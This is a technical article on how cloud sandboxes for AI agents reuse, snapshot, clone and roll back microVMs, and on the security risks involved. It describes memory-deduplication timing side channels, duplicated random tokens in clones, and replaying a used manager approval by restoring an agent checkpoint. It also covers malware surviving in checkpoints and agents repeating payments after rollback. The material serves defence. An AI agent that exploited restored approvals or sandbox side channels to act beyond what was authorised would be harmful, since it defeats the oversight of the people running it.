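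When an AgentCore session ends, AWS terminates the microVM and says its "memory is sanitized". The AgentCore documentation page *microVMs* doesn't explain what that means. AWS could be overwriting the memory with zeros or destroying an encryption key. The AgentCore documentation also doesn't specify whether sanitization covers copies in the host's page cache or whether anyone outside AWS has tested it.

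AWS has been more specific about its other services. *9.3 Overview of Security Processes*, a copy of an older AWS white paper, says that EC2's hypervisor set guests' memory to zero and that its storage software reset every disk block a customer had used. This applies to machines running on the Xen hypervisor, which AWS has largely replaced with Nitro.

Even a standard Linux host clears memory before another guest can use it, so the missing detail isn't evidence of a leak. The omission mainly affects customers whose auditors need to know the clearing method.

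The timing of sanitizing matters more in a newer version of AgentCore, which can start agents from a snapshot and reclaims memory as an agent releases it. Some of a session's memory may therefore move to another machine while the session is still running, but AWS mentions sanitizing only at the end of the session.

### How Lambda reuses environments

Lambda's original function service reuses machines more freely. Agache and colleagues describe a function that adds one to a counter and returns the result. The count keeps rising across separate requests because Lambda sends many of them, one after another, to the same process in the same microVM.

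Lambda freezes the environment between requests, as AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* explains. Variables stay in memory, and AWS warns that files in the temporary directory will still be there if Lambda reuses the environment. A function that has to load a large file or log in to a database can then avoid repeating that work. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, data can remain for hours.

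AWS never reuses an environment for another customer or for a different version of the function. But the customer is the owner of the AWS account, who may have thousands of users. Suppose the tax company from the earlier example runs its calculations in a Lambda function, and the code stores Alice's income in a variable without clearing it afterward. If Bob's request then goes to the same environment, a bug could include Alice's income in Bob's tax return. AWS's rule allows this reuse because both requests are for the same version of one company's function.

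The company could create a separate function for every user, but this may mean deploying and maintaining tens of thousands of functions, according to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, an account of a conference talk. It could instead write its own code to erase data between users, but it would have to find every variable, file and connection that might hold that data.

AWS (2025) introduced a third option called tenant isolation mode. The company using Lambda sends a tenant ID with each request, and Lambda reuses an idle environment that already belongs to that tenant or creates a new one if none is available. Lambda never sends another tenant's requests to that environment. AWS says the company can then safely keep a tenant's settings in memory without writing its own isolation code.

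AWS's *Tenant isolation* lists the costs and limits of this mode:

- Requests more often have to wait for a new environment, and AWS charges for each one it creates.
- The mode doesn't work with Lambda's features for preparing environments in advance or starting them from snapshots.
- An account may have 2,500 of these environments, active or idle, for every 1,000 requests it may run at once. A service with 10,000 occasional users might therefore be unable to keep one ready for each.
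- All tenants use the same AWS role. If that role can read every customer's records, hostile code in Alice's environment can read Bob's records from the database.

Customers decide when a Lambda MicroVM ends, but AWS limits each one to 8 hours in total, including time suspended. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) describes how a machine can suspend when its user stops working and later resume with its installed packages and files intact. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* tells developers to check network connections and cached data when a machine resumes, because some connections may no longer work.

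The table compares the choices AWS offers.

| Service | Who may use the environment next | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda function, default | Anyone whose request calls the same version of the function | Erase one user's data before the next request |
| Lambda function, tenant isolation mode | The same tenant | Send the correct tenant ID, and limit what the common role can access |
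| Lambda MicroVM | Anyone the customer's application connects to it | Keep each machine for one user, and end it afterwards |
| AgentCore microVM | The same session | Match each session to the correct user |

None of these services gives one AWS customer a machine that another has used. The main danger is that a company mixes up its own users, and how much it must do to prevent that depends on the service it chooses.

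### A system that recycles environments

*TRENV-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recycling pool that can pass an environment from any function to any other. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, built it because creating a new container can be slow on a busy server. They measured 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds to set up the network, 10 to 800 milliseconds for the file system and 30 to 400 milliseconds for the resource limits.

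Suppose function X has just finished in a container and a request for function Y is next. TrEnv-X does the following:

1. It stops all of X's processes and closes their network connections.
2. It deletes every file that X created or changed. These files are in a separate writable layer, so the system can empty that layer without checking the rest of the disk. It then remounts the file system so that the kernel doesn't keep old records of those files.
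3. It replaces the software that only X needed with Y's, and applies Y's processor and memory limits.
4. It restores Y's processes from a saved copy. Their memory starts as a read-only template that many functions can use, and the kernel makes a private copy of a page when Y first writes to it.

For containers, this usually takes less than 10 milliseconds. For one encryption function on a busy server, 99% of starts took no more than 15 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for a common method of restoring containers.

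TrEnv-X keeps the container's network settings, such as firewall rules and routes, and its traffic counters from one function to the next. The counters reveal only how much data earlier functions transferred. A leftover route could do more harm by misdirecting the next function's traffic. In Huang and colleagues' tests, no function changed these settings, and an ordinary container usually lacks the capability to change them. The researchers recommend building a new network environment for functions that change these settings or need very strong security.

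The microVM version reuses less. Its pool holds the namespaces and control groups that surround each VMM on the host, and TrEnv-X restores a separate guest inside them. This is much safer than cleaning a guest and reusing it, because the next agent doesn't get a guest kernel that a hostile predecessor might have altered.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge four security limits:

- Every copy of a function starts with the same memory layout. Operating systems normally randomise the layout to make attacks harder.
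- Different functions can use the same physical copy of identical memory, which may leak information through timing. The researchers suggest limiting this to functions that belong to one user.
- Several agents can use one web browser, each with its own tabs, and may unintentionally share cookies. If one agent logs in to a shop, another that opens the same site might find itself in the first user's account.
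- The system moves memory between servers and would need encryption to protect it on the way.

The browser is the most serious problem for agents. The researchers ran up to ten agents in one browser with no further isolation between them, and considered only agents that don't handle sensitive data. Browser profiles with separate cookies could help, but the agents would still depend on one large program to isolate them.

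The researchers claim, based on their analysis of the design, that cleaning leaves no data from the previous function. Their experiments measured speed and memory use. A convincing security test would place recognisable data in every part of an environment, recycle the environment, and then have the next function search for that data, preferably with root access.

### How many machines a single-use pool needs

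A single-use pool avoids most of these questions, but its waiting machines take up memory. The pool's size depends on how often new agents arrive and how long it takes to prepare a machine.

Suppose an average of 2 new agents arrive every second, and the operator starts preparing a replacement whenever an agent takes a machine. If preparation takes 6 seconds, the machines in preparation at any moment are replacements for those taken in the last 6 seconds, an average of 2 × 6 = 12. This is Little's law, which Agache and colleagues use to estimate the size of Lambda's pool.

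A pool of 12 would still be too small, because arrivals are uneven. If agents arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number N that arrive in 6 seconds follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of m = 12:

P(N = k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Suppose the pool has S machines, counting both those that are ready and those in preparation. A new agent gets a machine immediately if N, the number of other agents that arrived in the previous 6 seconds, is at most S − 1. The operator needs the smallest S for which P(N ≤ S − 1) is at least 99%.

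Summing the formula's values from k = 0 gives P(N ≤ 11) = 46.2%, so a pool of 12 machines would serve fewer than half of new agents immediately. P(N ≤ 20) = 98.8%, just short of the target, and P(N ≤ 21) = 99.4%, so the pool needs 22 machines.

If preparation takes 0.1 seconds, the mean falls to 0.2. Then P(N ≤ 1) = e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 98.2%, and P(N ≤ 2) = e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) = 99.9%, so 3 machines are enough. The table assumes that each machine takes up 512 megabytes from when its preparation begins.

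| Time to prepare a machine | Average arrivals in that time | Machines in the pool | New agents served at once | Memory for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 12 | 22 | 99.4% | 11 GB |
| 1 second | 2 | 7 | 99.5% | 3.5 GB |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.2 | 3 | 99.9% | 1.5 GB |

The pool's 11 gigabytes are a small part of the memory a service of this size needs. If each agent works for 8 minutes, about 960 are active at any time, and at 512 megabytes each they need 480 gigabytes. The pool adds 2.3% to that.

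These pool sizes are minimums, because real arrivals come in bursts. One user who starts 30 agents together would empty a pool of 22. Preparing many machines at once also makes each one take longer. Huang and colleagues found that network setup took 400 milliseconds when they started 15 containers together, and that it could add up to 600 milliseconds to a Firecracker start under heavy load. An operator should size the pool using preparation times measured on a busy server, and keep some extra machines in reserve.

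### When reuse saves anything

Reusing a machine saves the time and processor work of preparing another, which matters more when the agent's task is short. Six seconds of preparation is 1.2% of the total time for an 8-minute coding task, but 86% for a one-second calculation. If preparation takes 0.1 seconds, it is 9% of the total time even for the one-second calculation.

Keeping a used machine ready also takes memory. *AQUIFER* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) reports that cloud providers commonly keep a function's environment for 10 minutes after its last request. In records from Microsoft's Azure, 80% of these environments received 16 or fewer requests before they went idle.

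Each machine in the 22-machine pool spends an average of 22 ÷ 2 = 11 seconds there, including its preparation, so 16 new machines would spend a total of 176 seconds in the pool. A single reused machine could handle the same 16 requests, but it would then wait at least 600 seconds before the operator shut it down. At these rates, reuse saves memory only if a machine serves more than about 55 requests before it goes idle. Reuse still saves the processor work of preparing the other machines, and a less busy service might prefer it because a single-use machine could wait in the pool for hours.

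Recycling machines between owners brings even less benefit. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on a busy server, 99% of starts took no more than 13 milliseconds with a recycled container, compared with 49 and 90 milliseconds for two systems that restored a microVM for each function. Those two systems recycled network namespaces but not guests. The larger difference, 77 milliseconds, would add 2.4% to the shortest agent task in their study, which took 3.2 seconds, and 0.04% to the longest.

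TrEnv-X used up to 61% less memory than E2B's system but started agents at about the same speed. The memory savings came largely from sharing browsers and file data, so an operator who wants them doesn't have to give one owner's used VM to another.

Reuse is most valuable when an agent continues the same work. A developer who returns after lunch wants the same files, installed packages and running test server, and a new machine would have to rebuild them all. Suspending the machine can preserve them without keeping its memory on the server. InfoQ quotes one reader's calculation that the smallest practical Lambda MicroVM costs $3.03 a day if it never suspends, or about $1 for an 8-hour session.

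For unrelated tasks, reusing a machine makes sense only if the tasks are short, preparation is slow, and all the tasks belong to one owner who accepts that each can read and change what the last one left. An operator can often speed up preparation instead. Restoring a microVM from a snapshot can take less than a tenth of a second, so a few spare machines are enough. However, every machine restored this way starts with any secrets the snapshot contains.

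## Checkpoints, clones and the secrets they carry

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a running machine. An operator can restore the same snapshot many times. Each restored machine, called a clone, continues from the instruction where the original stopped, with the same programs running and the same data in memory. Operators use snapshots to start agents quickly, to suspend an agent while its user is away, and to undo an agent's mistakes.

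Destroying a microVM normally discards everything in its memory. A snapshot saves that memory to a file, which someone can copy, keep for years or restore for the wrong user.

### How Firecracker saves and restores a machine

Firecracker pauses the guest's virtual processors and then writes two files. The memory file holds the guest's memory, and the state file holds the processors' register values and the state of the emulated devices, such as the network card. Firecracker doesn't copy the virtual disk, so the operator has to save a matching copy before the machine continues.

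A full snapshot of a guest with 512 megabytes of memory needs a memory file of about that size. Firecracker can also save only the pages that have changed since the last snapshot, and the operator merges these changes into the first file.

Reading 512 megabytes from a disk that delivers 1 gigabyte a second would take about half a second. Firecracker avoids most of that wait by starting the guest before its memory has loaded. The host's kernel reads each page from the memory file when the guest first uses it. If the guest changes a page, the host makes a private copy, leaving the file unchanged for other clones. According to Firecracker's *Handling snapshot memory loading*, the operator can instead have a separate program supply the pages, which is useful when the file is on another server.

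An older version of Firecracker's snapshot guide sets a target of under 8 milliseconds for resuming a 512-megabyte machine on an Intel server. After resuming, the guest is delayed the first time it uses each page of memory, which is one reason the restored web server in *Nanvix* needed 69 milliseconds to send its first reply. The operator must also keep the memory file unchanged while any clone is running from it.

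A restored guest may have lost its network connections, and in that version of Firecracker its clock continued from the time of the snapshot. Until something corrects the clock, a program in the guest might accept an expired login token.

### Base snapshots and session checkpoints

An operator takes a base snapshot before any user's data reaches the machine, and can then start many users' agents from it. A session checkpoint contains one user's work, so the operator must restore it only for that user.

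| | Base snapshot | Session checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The guest's kernel, language software and libraries | All of that, plus the user's files, conversation and open logins |
| Who may receive a clone | Any user of that software | Only the user whose session it was |
| Main danger | Clones repeat values that should be unique | Another user gets the data, or old permissions and malware return |
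| When to delete it | When a software update replaces it | When the user no longer needs to resume |

Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, describes how to build base snapshots in layers. The operator boots a machine and saves it as the first layer, then restores that snapshot, starts a language runtime such as Python, and saves only the changes as the second. A third layer holds the changes from loading a customer's code. Suppose the first layer takes 60 megabytes, the second 100 and each customer's layer 40. A hundred customers then need 60 + 100 + 100 × 40 = 4,160 megabytes, compared with 20,000 for a hundred complete snapshots.

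A base snapshot is safe to share only if no secret was ever in the machine. Suppose the operator uses an access token to download a private package, then deletes the token and takes the snapshot. The token may still be in the memory file, because Firecracker also saves memory that the guest's kernel has freed. The operator can avoid this by preparing the disk on one machine and taking the snapshot from a new one that never held the token.

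### Two clones that issue the same token

Programs get random numbers from a generator, an algorithm that keeps a hidden state and computes each number from it. The kernel first sets this state from unpredictable events, such as the exact timing of signals from devices. The same state always produces the same numbers.

Suppose the tax company from the earlier examples runs its website on clones of one base snapshot. When a customer logs in, the website creates a random session token, which the customer's browser sends back with each request. Real generators have an enormous number of possible states, but this toy one has only 16, numbered 0 to 15. It computes each new number as

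next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The generator's state was 7 when the company took the snapshot, and each token consists of four numbers.

| Machine | Starting state | First number | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 7 | (5 × 7 + 3) mod 16 = 6 | 6-1-8-11 |
| Clone B | 7 | (5 × 7 + 3) mod 16 = 6 | 6-1-8-11 |
| Clone B with a new starting state | 12 | (5 × 12 + 3) mod 16 = 15 | 15-14-9-0 |

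Two clones that start with the same random number generator state will generate the same first session token. Clone A gives it to Alice, and clone B gives it to Bob. The website keeps all its sessions in one database, so when Bob's browser sends the token, the website may find Alice's session and show Bob her tax return without a break-in. If the clones had independent generators, the chance of two particular 128-bit tokens matching would be 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion.

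*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by Brooker and colleagues at AWS, describes other consequences. Some common encryption methods need a number never used before with the same key, and repeating it breaks their security. Payment services often use a random request ID to recognise retries, so if two clones send different payments under one ID, the service may ignore the second. Clones may also wait the same "random" interval before retrying a failed request, and overload a server by all retrying at once.

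Two copies are enough to cause these problems, and the original machine counts as one. According to Firecracker's guide, it is secure to take a snapshot, end the original and restore the snapshot once. If the original instead resumes work and a clone later starts from the same state, the guide describes both as potentially insecure, even if they never run at the same time.

### From the VMM to the application

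Linux's own random number generator is the easier one to repair. It mixes in fresh timing data and, on most modern processors, random numbers from the hardware, so clones soon begin to produce different output. But Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* advises operators to assume that the old state still affects the output until the kernel has reseeded the generator (given it a new starting state).

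VMGenID, short for Virtual Machine Generation ID, tells the guest's kernel when to do this. Microsoft introduced it in 2012 for its own hypervisor. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the ID is a random 128-bit number that changes when someone restores or clones a machine but stays the same when a machine merely pauses, reboots or moves to another host. With Firecracker, the new ID reaches an application as follows:

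1. Firecracker loads the snapshot and writes a new ID into a reserved part of the guest's memory. It also prepares a notification for the guest.
2. The virtual processors resume, and the guest's programs continue from where they stopped.
3. The guest's kernel handles the notification, mixes the new ID into its generator and reseeds it immediately.
4. An application that now asks the kernel for a random number gets a different one in each clone.

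Between steps 2 and 3, a program can run before the kernel has reseeded. The website might create a token in that moment, so it is safest not to send a clone any requests until its kernel has reseeded.

The guest also needs a kernel that supports VMGenID, which Linux has done since version 5.18 on most PCs and servers. But according to the release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0, published in 2026, the emulated device had the wrong hardware ID, which kept Linux's driver from attaching to it correctly on kernels before 6.10. The developers have fixed this, but the bug is a good reason to test two clones instead of assuming that the mechanism works.

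VMGenID does nothing by itself for applications that have their own random number generators. Many programs use one because asking the kernel for every number would be slower. The generator keeps its state in the program's memory, so it continues from the old state after the kernel reseeds.

Brooker and colleagues proposed a Linux setting called MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND to fix this. A program uses it to mark the memory pages that hold its generator's state, and the kernel fills those pages with zeros when the machine suspends, before they are saved. After the restore, the program detects the zeros and asks the kernel for a new state. A program can also mark the pages that hold its passwords and keys, so that they never reach the snapshot file, and fetch them again when it resumes.

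The check slows programs very little in normal use. Brooker and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in the random number generator in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A program that just added one to a counter ran 13 times slower, but only because it did so little other work. Adoption is the larger problem, since every program has to mark its own pages. Developers should also confirm that their guest's kernel supports the setting.

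Applications can also detect a restore themselves. Brooker and colleagues proposed a counter for this, but Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) still described it as an experiment. VMClock, a virtual device that mainly helps guests keep accurate time, now offers a similar counter. Firecracker added VMClock in March 2026, and a change to the Linux kernel (2026) added support for its counter.

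The UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* specifies a counter that changes on the same events as VMGenID. The counter has already changed when the virtual processors resume, so an application can check it before generating a number instead of waiting for a notification.

Firecracker's guide also mentions a notice that Linux 6.8 sends to applications after reseeding, but kernel developers have disagreed about it. In *Revert "vmgenid*, Donenfeld (2024) asked to have it removed because it had apparently been added to Linux by mistake. Three months later, a developer on the Linux kernel mailing list (2024) proposed sending such a notice again.

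| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| VMGenID | Numbers that applications request from the kernel | Generators inside applications, and values created before the snapshot |
| MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND | Generators and secrets in the pages a program has marked | Anything the program didn't mark |
| VMClock's counter | Generators in applications that check the counter | Applications that don't check it |

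None of these remedies helps if a program creates a token, the operator takes a snapshot, and the program then uses the token. Every clone will use the same token, even though it was random when the program created it. The operator can prevent this by taking snapshots only when the program has no work in progress.

### AWS's rules for Lambda MicroVMs

Lambda MicroVMs start from a snapshot that AWS takes when a customer builds an image. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshot includes every running process, the whole disk and any open network connections. Anything the customer's code creates during the build is therefore the same in every machine started from the image.

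AWS gives developers four main rules:

- Create unique IDs, secrets and random values after a microVM starts. If the build has already created some, replace them in the `/run` hook, which is code that Lambda calls when it starts a machine from the image.
- Use a secure generator that gets its randomness from the kernel. The standard secure generators in recent versions of Java, Node.js, Python and .NET do this by default.
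- If the application uses OpenSSL, install the version that AWS has changed to work with snapshots. AWS includes it in one of its base images and also offers it as a separate package.
- Check any connection opened during the build, and reopen it if necessary. AWS's own software libraries usually do this automatically.

The tax company can therefore load its tax tables and Python libraries during the build, which saves time on every start. It should use the `/run` hook to create the key that signs its session tokens, or to fetch that key from a separate service.

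These rules depend on developers knowing what their software does. A library might create an ID when a program loads it, without the developer noticing. Developers can check for this by starting two microVMs from the same image and comparing their IDs, keys and first random numbers. Firecracker's guide adds that some Linux systems save a random seed in a file, which operators should delete before taking a snapshot. It also warns that Linux's boot ID, which programs sometimes use to identify a machine, is the same in every clone.

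Like the copies in TrEnv-X, clones share the same memory layout. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) recommends taking a new snapshot periodically, so that an attacker can't use what they learn about one layout indefinitely.

### How identical pages reveal a neighbour's data

Clones start with much the same memory, so an operator can save space by letting guests share identical pages. Agache and colleagues advise against this in public clouds. On Linux, the feature is called kernel same-page merging (KSM). If a guest writes to a merged page, the host first makes a private copy, as it does for pages from a snapshot.

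Making that copy takes longer than an ordinary write. A guest can sometimes tell, by timing a write to one of its own pages, that the host had merged the page with an identical one held by another program or guest. Suzaki and colleagues showed in 2011 that this could reveal which applications were running in a neighbouring virtual machine, according to *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017). *Memory Under Siege* (2025) reviews later work that used the same effect to learn how a neighbour's memory was arranged.

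This kind of leak lets an attacker confirm a guess about a whole page. It works well for finding out which version of a program a neighbour uses, because there are few possibilities, but a long random key is much harder to guess.

Firecracker's production guide tells operators to turn off kernel samepage merging (KSM). The setting is worth checking because *Remote Memory-Deduplication Attacks* (2021) reports that Ubuntu 20.04 enabled merging by default for KVM machines. In June 2026, bacarrdy, in *vmm*, proposed a Firecracker option to make guests' memory available for merging. The option would have been off by default and carried a warning, but the maintainers declined it because of the danger to hosts with several tenants. An operator who runs only one tenant's agents might reasonably accept that risk to save memory.

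### SnapShare

Snapshot files can leak in a similar way without KSM. A cloud provider usually keeps snapshots in central storage and caches the parts that each server has used recently. If two tenants' snapshots contain the same page and the server caches only one copy, the second tenant's machine loads that page faster, and the tenant can learn from this that someone else's snapshot contains it. Encrypting the stored files doesn't hide this timing difference.

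AWS Lambda avoids this by never sharing snapshot data between tenants, but the provider then has to store and transfer many copies of the same software. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to share only the harmless part. In snapshots of 17 small programs written in Go, Python and Node.js, about 70% of the data matched pages from common infrastructure: the booted guest, its system files and the image that held the program. About half of the pages that a machine needed to start and answer its first request also matched.

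SnapShare compares each 4-kilobyte page with a list of pages that the provider has approved. Tenants can share a single copy of a page only if every byte matches. All other pages stay private, and SnapShare keeps separate copies for different tenants even if their private pages are identical. A library page that came from a public image therefore counts as private if it now contains part of a customer's password.

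SnapShare needed 39% less central storage and 38% less cache space than a system with no sharing between tenants. Unrestricted sharing would have saved slightly more, but SnapShare's storage use was within 6% of that design's and its cache use within 3%. When Kondrashov and colleagues left out the image pages, which vary more between programs, SnapShare still used 31% less cache space. These savings are smaller than 70% because the provider must keep at least one copy of each approved page, and some pages appear in only one snapshot.

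The results are good evidence that most of the benefit comes from data that a provider can safely disclose. Three of the researchers work at AWS, which knows the problem well, but they tested small web functions, not agents. A coding agent's session may contain a large project and a browser's memory, so it would probably have more private data.

SnapShare can still reveal that a tenant uses an approved page, for example one from a particular version of a library. The provider has to decide whether that matters, and if researchers find a flaw in a library, the provider can remove it from the list. SnapShare also relies on approved images containing no secrets.

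### Rolling an agent back

An agent that has installed the wrong package or deleted a file can sometimes repair the damage itself, but returning to an earlier checkpoint is more reliable. Some harnesses do this constantly, letting an agent try several solutions from the same checkpoint, test each one and continue from the best.

The harness has to restore files and running programs together. If it restores only the files, a program may continue with data from a file that no longer exists. If it restores only the program, the program may overwrite newer files using old information. Saving the whole machine solves this but copies a lot of data that hasn't changed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that one step of a coding agent changed 12.2% of its process memory on average and about 0.005% of its files.

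DeltaBox, which runs inside a Firecracker microVM, saves only the changes:

1. When the agent finishes a step, DeltaBox makes the file system's writable layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer.
2. It creates a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The two use the same physical memory until one of them changes a page.
3. While the model is working on its next reply, DeltaBox also saves the process to disk, in case the frozen duplicate later has to make room for something else.
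4. To roll back, DeltaBox switches the file system to the earlier layers and then starts a new process from the frozen duplicate.

| System | Time to save | Time to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another system that saves whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms from the frozen process, 9.3 ms from disk |

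The agent never waits for DeltaBox's 10.8 milliseconds, because the model takes longer than that to reply. In software-repair tasks that needed frequent rollbacks, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the older methods and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores less. The guest's kernel keeps running during a rollback, so the rollback can undo a mistake but not an attack that took over that kernel. An operator who suspects such an attack should destroy the microVM.

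VMGenID doesn't help with these rollbacks either, because the virtual machine itself never restarts from a snapshot. If DeltaBox starts several processes from one frozen duplicate, their internal random number generators may all have the same state. Since 2017, Linux has had a remedy for duplicated processes in MADV_WIPEONFORK, which clears marked pages in the new process.

### What remains changed outside the sandbox

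Rolling back a microVM does not undo changes an agent has made on other companies' computers. If an agent updates a customer database hosted by another company and saves a report about the changes in the microVM, restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the report but leaves the database updates in place.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that can undo some of these outside changes. It passes the agent's requests to other services through a proxy, which records how to reverse each supported action. For example, before the agent changes a customer's address, the proxy saves the old one. If the agent or its user later rolls back, Planarian restores the old address along with the local files and processes. The agent then receives a description of what it tried, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. In tests on system and database administration,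 Planarian added 1% to 3% to task time.

The method works only if the service offers a way to reverse the action. Planarian can delete a calendar entry that the agent created, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. The recipient of a payment may refuse to refund it, and the only remedy for a leaked password is to replace it. Reversing a change can also do new damage if a colleague has edited the same record since.

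A restored agent may also repeat an action because it no longer remembers the first attempt. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that used reference numbers to recognise duplicate payments. In all 10 trials with a restore, the agent made the payment again and chose a new reference number, so the bank accepted it as a different payment. This happened in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The test used one model and imitation services, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions from users of 12 agent frameworks.

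This agent caused trouble by changing a number that should have stayed the same, unlike clones, which repeat numbers that should differ. The harness can prevent the second payment by keeping a record of completed actions outside the checkpoint and checking it before the agent acts. ACRFence would add such a record and use a second model to judge whether a new request repeats an old one, but the researchers haven't built it yet.

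Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also restore a permission it has already used. If a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and someone then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval, the agent holds the approval again. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

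*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back, and it describes the security of rollback as the least studied part of the field.

### Restoring a compromise

A checkpoint saves any malware in the microVM along with the agent's work. Suppose a coding agent installs a malicious package at 10:20 and the operator saves a checkpoint at 10:30. At 11:00, the operator notices the malware and destroys the microVM, which stops it. If the user then resumes the agent from the 10:30 checkpoint in a new microVM, the malware continues running from where it was at 10:30.

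Restoring the 10:00 checkpoint removes the package, but any credentials the malware stole are still exposed. The restored agent may also reinstall the package, because it has the same instructions and no record of what went wrong. So the operator should block the package and replace every credential the agent could use before restoring anything.

Operators often don't know exactly when an attack began, and in that case it is safer to start from a clean base snapshot and copy over only reviewed files. The base snapshot needs protection too, because malicious code that runs while the operator prepares the snapshot will be present in every clone. The npm worm of August 2026, which ran during installation, could have spread this way.

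A security check can become misleading after a rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a rollback then restores the old files but keeps the agent's newer notes, the agent may release the infected project as safe. This can happen in some coding tools because they let users restore files and conversation separately. Restoring the whole machine keeps the two consistent, but a scan result stored in an outside database would still be wrong. The harness should record which version of the files a scan covered, and scan again after any rollback that changes them.

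### Rules for keeping checkpoints

Firecracker leaves the protection of snapshot files to the operator. According to the older guide, Firecracker treats these files as trusted and makes only a simple check on the state file, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes. The operator should encrypt each session checkpoint with its own key and store the key on a different system. Before a restore, the operator's software should also verify a digital signature that covers the memory, state and disk files together with the owner's identity. The signature check will fail if someone with write access to the storage has altered a checkpoint, combined parts of two, or attached one user's checkpoint to another user's account. An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so the software also needs a separate record of which checkpoints it may restore.

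Checkpoints should expire automatically. According to Wu and colleagues, E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, and LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, sets no default limit on its saved history. Suppose a service saves 1,000 sessions a day at 2 gigabytes each. After 30 days without deletion, a thief who got into the storage could take 60 terabytes of data from 30,000 sessions. If checkpoints expire after 24 hours, the service never holds more than about 2 terabytes. The right period depends on how soon users normally return. Work they want to keep longer is safer saved as ordinary files than as a copy of the machine's memory.

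Before deleting a checkpoint, the operator has to end any machine still running from it, because Firecracker needs the memory file for as long as the machine runs. The operator then has to delete every copy, including cached pages, backups and later snapshots that contain the same data. Destroying the encryption key makes any forgotten copy unreadable, unless someone has saved a decrypted version.

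Credentials should expire sooner than the checkpoints that contain them. If an agent's token lasts 15 minutes, the token in a checkpoint from the previous day has expired, and the restored agent has to request a new one. The service that issues tokens can then check whether the user still has permission.

Operators should replace base snapshots whenever the guest's kernel or an installed package gets a security fix. A clone starts with the software that was in memory when the operator took the snapshot, so updating the original machine afterwards doesn't protect agents started from the old snapshot.
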